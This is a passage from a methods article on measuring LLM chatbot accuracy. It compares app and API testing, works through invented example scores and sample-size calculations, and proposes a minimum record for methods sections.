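4. She has the answers graded by someone who doesn't know which condition they came from.

Here are some invented accuracy scores:

| | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| API | 90% | 88% |
| App | 86.6% | 80% |

The four scores allow several comparisons:

| Comparison | Points | What it identifies |
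|---|---|---|
| B minus A, API | −2 | Effect of the wording at this endpoint |
| B minus A, app | −6.6 | Effect of the wording on top of the app's own instructions |
| App minus API, with A | −3.4 | Combined effect of everything that differs between the routes, perhaps including the weights |
| App's effect of B minus the API's | −4.6 | How much the effect of the wording depends on the route |

The last number is the interaction. If it is far from zero, she can't use her API result to predict how much the same instruction would change the app. Part of the interaction may arise because the app may insert custom instructions at a different point from an API system prompt. She could remove that difference by putting the instruction at the top of the user's message in all four conditions, but she would then be testing a user's instruction.

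Wang and colleagues' experiment with leaked system prompts included three of the four conditions in a similar design. It lacked the app without its hidden prompt, a condition only the provider can run. Adding that condition would let researchers check whether the prompt has the same effect in the app as in the API.

If a model has public weights, researchers can test a local copy as a third surface, as in the three-way comparison of refusals. Studies of long conversations also need the replay control.

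### How many questions it takes

The drop from 90 to 86.6 per cent in this example equals the average gap in the Stanford audit. To detect it with different questions in each condition, the number of questions needed per condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With these numbers:

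n = 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.116) / 0.034² ≈ 1,400

So she would need about 1,400 questions for the API and another 1,400 for the app. Asking 280 questions five times each would also produce 1,400 replies, but they wouldn't be 1,400 independent items, because a question that is hard on the first run is usually hard on the fifth.

She can do much better by sending the same questions through both routes. Questions that both routes get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. If D is the share of questions that exactly one route answers correctly, the number of questions is:

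n = 7.84 × (D − 0.034²) / 0.034²

| Share of questions on which the routes disagree (D) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20.7% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 670 |
| 6% | 400 |
| 4.2% | 280 |

In the first row, the two routes succeed and fail independently, so pairing gains nothing. The Stanford results suggest that real disagreement is much lower than in that row. Two API runs disagreed on 3.1 per cent of items, and two app runs on 5.2 per cent. If runs are independent once the question is fixed, the disagreement rate between an API run and an app run must be at least the average of those two rates, about 4.2 per cent. It is higher if different questions are hard on the two routes. A pilot with 100 questions would give her a rough value of D for her own material.

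Running each question several times also reduces the number of questions she needs, up to a point. If D is 6 per cent and the runs vary as much as they did at Stanford, five runs per question on each route would cut the number of questions from 400 to about 175 but raise the number of requests from 800 to 1,750. Even with unlimited runs she would need about 120 questions, because the size of the gap differs from question to question.

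The interaction is harder to detect because it combines the noise of four conditions. If each condition used different questions, she would need about 2,800 per condition to detect an interaction of 3.4 points. Many studies that compare two system prompts on two surfaces will be too small to detect one that size, and researchers shouldn't report a non-significant interaction as evidence that the surfaces behave alike.

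### Objections to testing the app

App testing is slow enough that Wang and colleagues cut six benchmarks from 28,659 items to 858. At their limit of 150 queries every three hours, asking 400 questions with each of two instructions would take 16 hours, and asking 1,400 would take 56. Most laboratories could tolerate these delays, but five runs of a full benchmark would be much harder to accommodate.

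The legal objection, that a platform's terms may forbid automation, is more serious. Wang and colleagues advise users of their tool to comply with the applicable terms and laws, which may rule out using it on some platforms. Researchers can instead have people type the questions by hand, as the Princeton team's assistants did, or ask the company for permission. If neither is practical, they can test the endpoint and limit their claims to it.

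Nobody can repeat an app test exactly, either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* asked ChatGPT 61 questions through its website without logging in, once in December 2024 and again in August 2026. Between the two tests, the model changed from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna. Technical details of both versions were unavailable, and the researchers couldn't verify whether the site had looked anything up. They could therefore compare what a visitor received each time without being able to attribute a difference to the model's weights.

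Studies of apps can't be repeated exactly, which is a real limit, but opinion polls share it. Another team can still repeat the procedure and see whether the result holds. API studies have a milder version of the same problem, and the software engineering guidelines place repeated studies of language models somewhere between reproducing a result with the original materials and replicating it with new ones. The limit is decisive for a study of the weights, so the researcher should use a local copy if there is one. But an API test, even an exactly repeatable one, would not measure what patients read on their screens.

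### A minimum record

The following would fit in half a page of a methods section or in an appendix:

| | App | API | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Product, model name on the screen, subscription, number of accounts | Host, model name requested, model name returned | Weights file and its fingerprint, numerical precision |
| Time and place | Dates, hours, country | Dates, hours, host's region if known | Software versions, hardware |
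| Instructions | Custom instructions in full | System prompt in full, or "none supplied" | System prompt and chat template |
| Settings | Mode, with memory, search and other tools on or off | Every value sent, plus tools and fallback | Every value, including the seed |
| Conversation | New or continued chat | Messages sent on each turn, any compaction | Messages sent on each turn |
| Replies | Full text, with screenshots of errors | Full response records, including stop reasons | Full text |

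Whichever route they use, researchers should also publish the questions, the number of runs per question, and the rule for counting refusals, errors and empty replies. If they use the app or the API, they should add that they couldn't see the provider's instructions and filters.

Some recent medical papers already state clearly what they tested. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, defines its unit of comparison as the chatbot product "under its recorded interface configuration", rather than the base model alone. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* limits its findings to specific replies from a five-day period and recommends repeated, synchronised queries for future work. *Safety and quality of public chatbots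 for lung cancer prognostic information* distinguishes product, model and interface, and notes that outsiders can't audit the routing or filters. However, it lacks a full record of account tiers and mode settings, which the researchers could have noted at the time.

If the researcher in the example wrote "the model gets 13 per cent of medication questions wrong", readers wouldn't know which of her four conditions she meant. For an invented product called Acme Chat, she could write: "Between 9 and 13 November 2026, we tested the Acme Chat website on 400 medication questions, using three paid accounts in Canada with memory and search off and the custom instruction 'Answer briefly'. It answered 86.6 per cent correctly, averaged over five runs. We could not verify which weights, hidden instructions or filters produced the replies."
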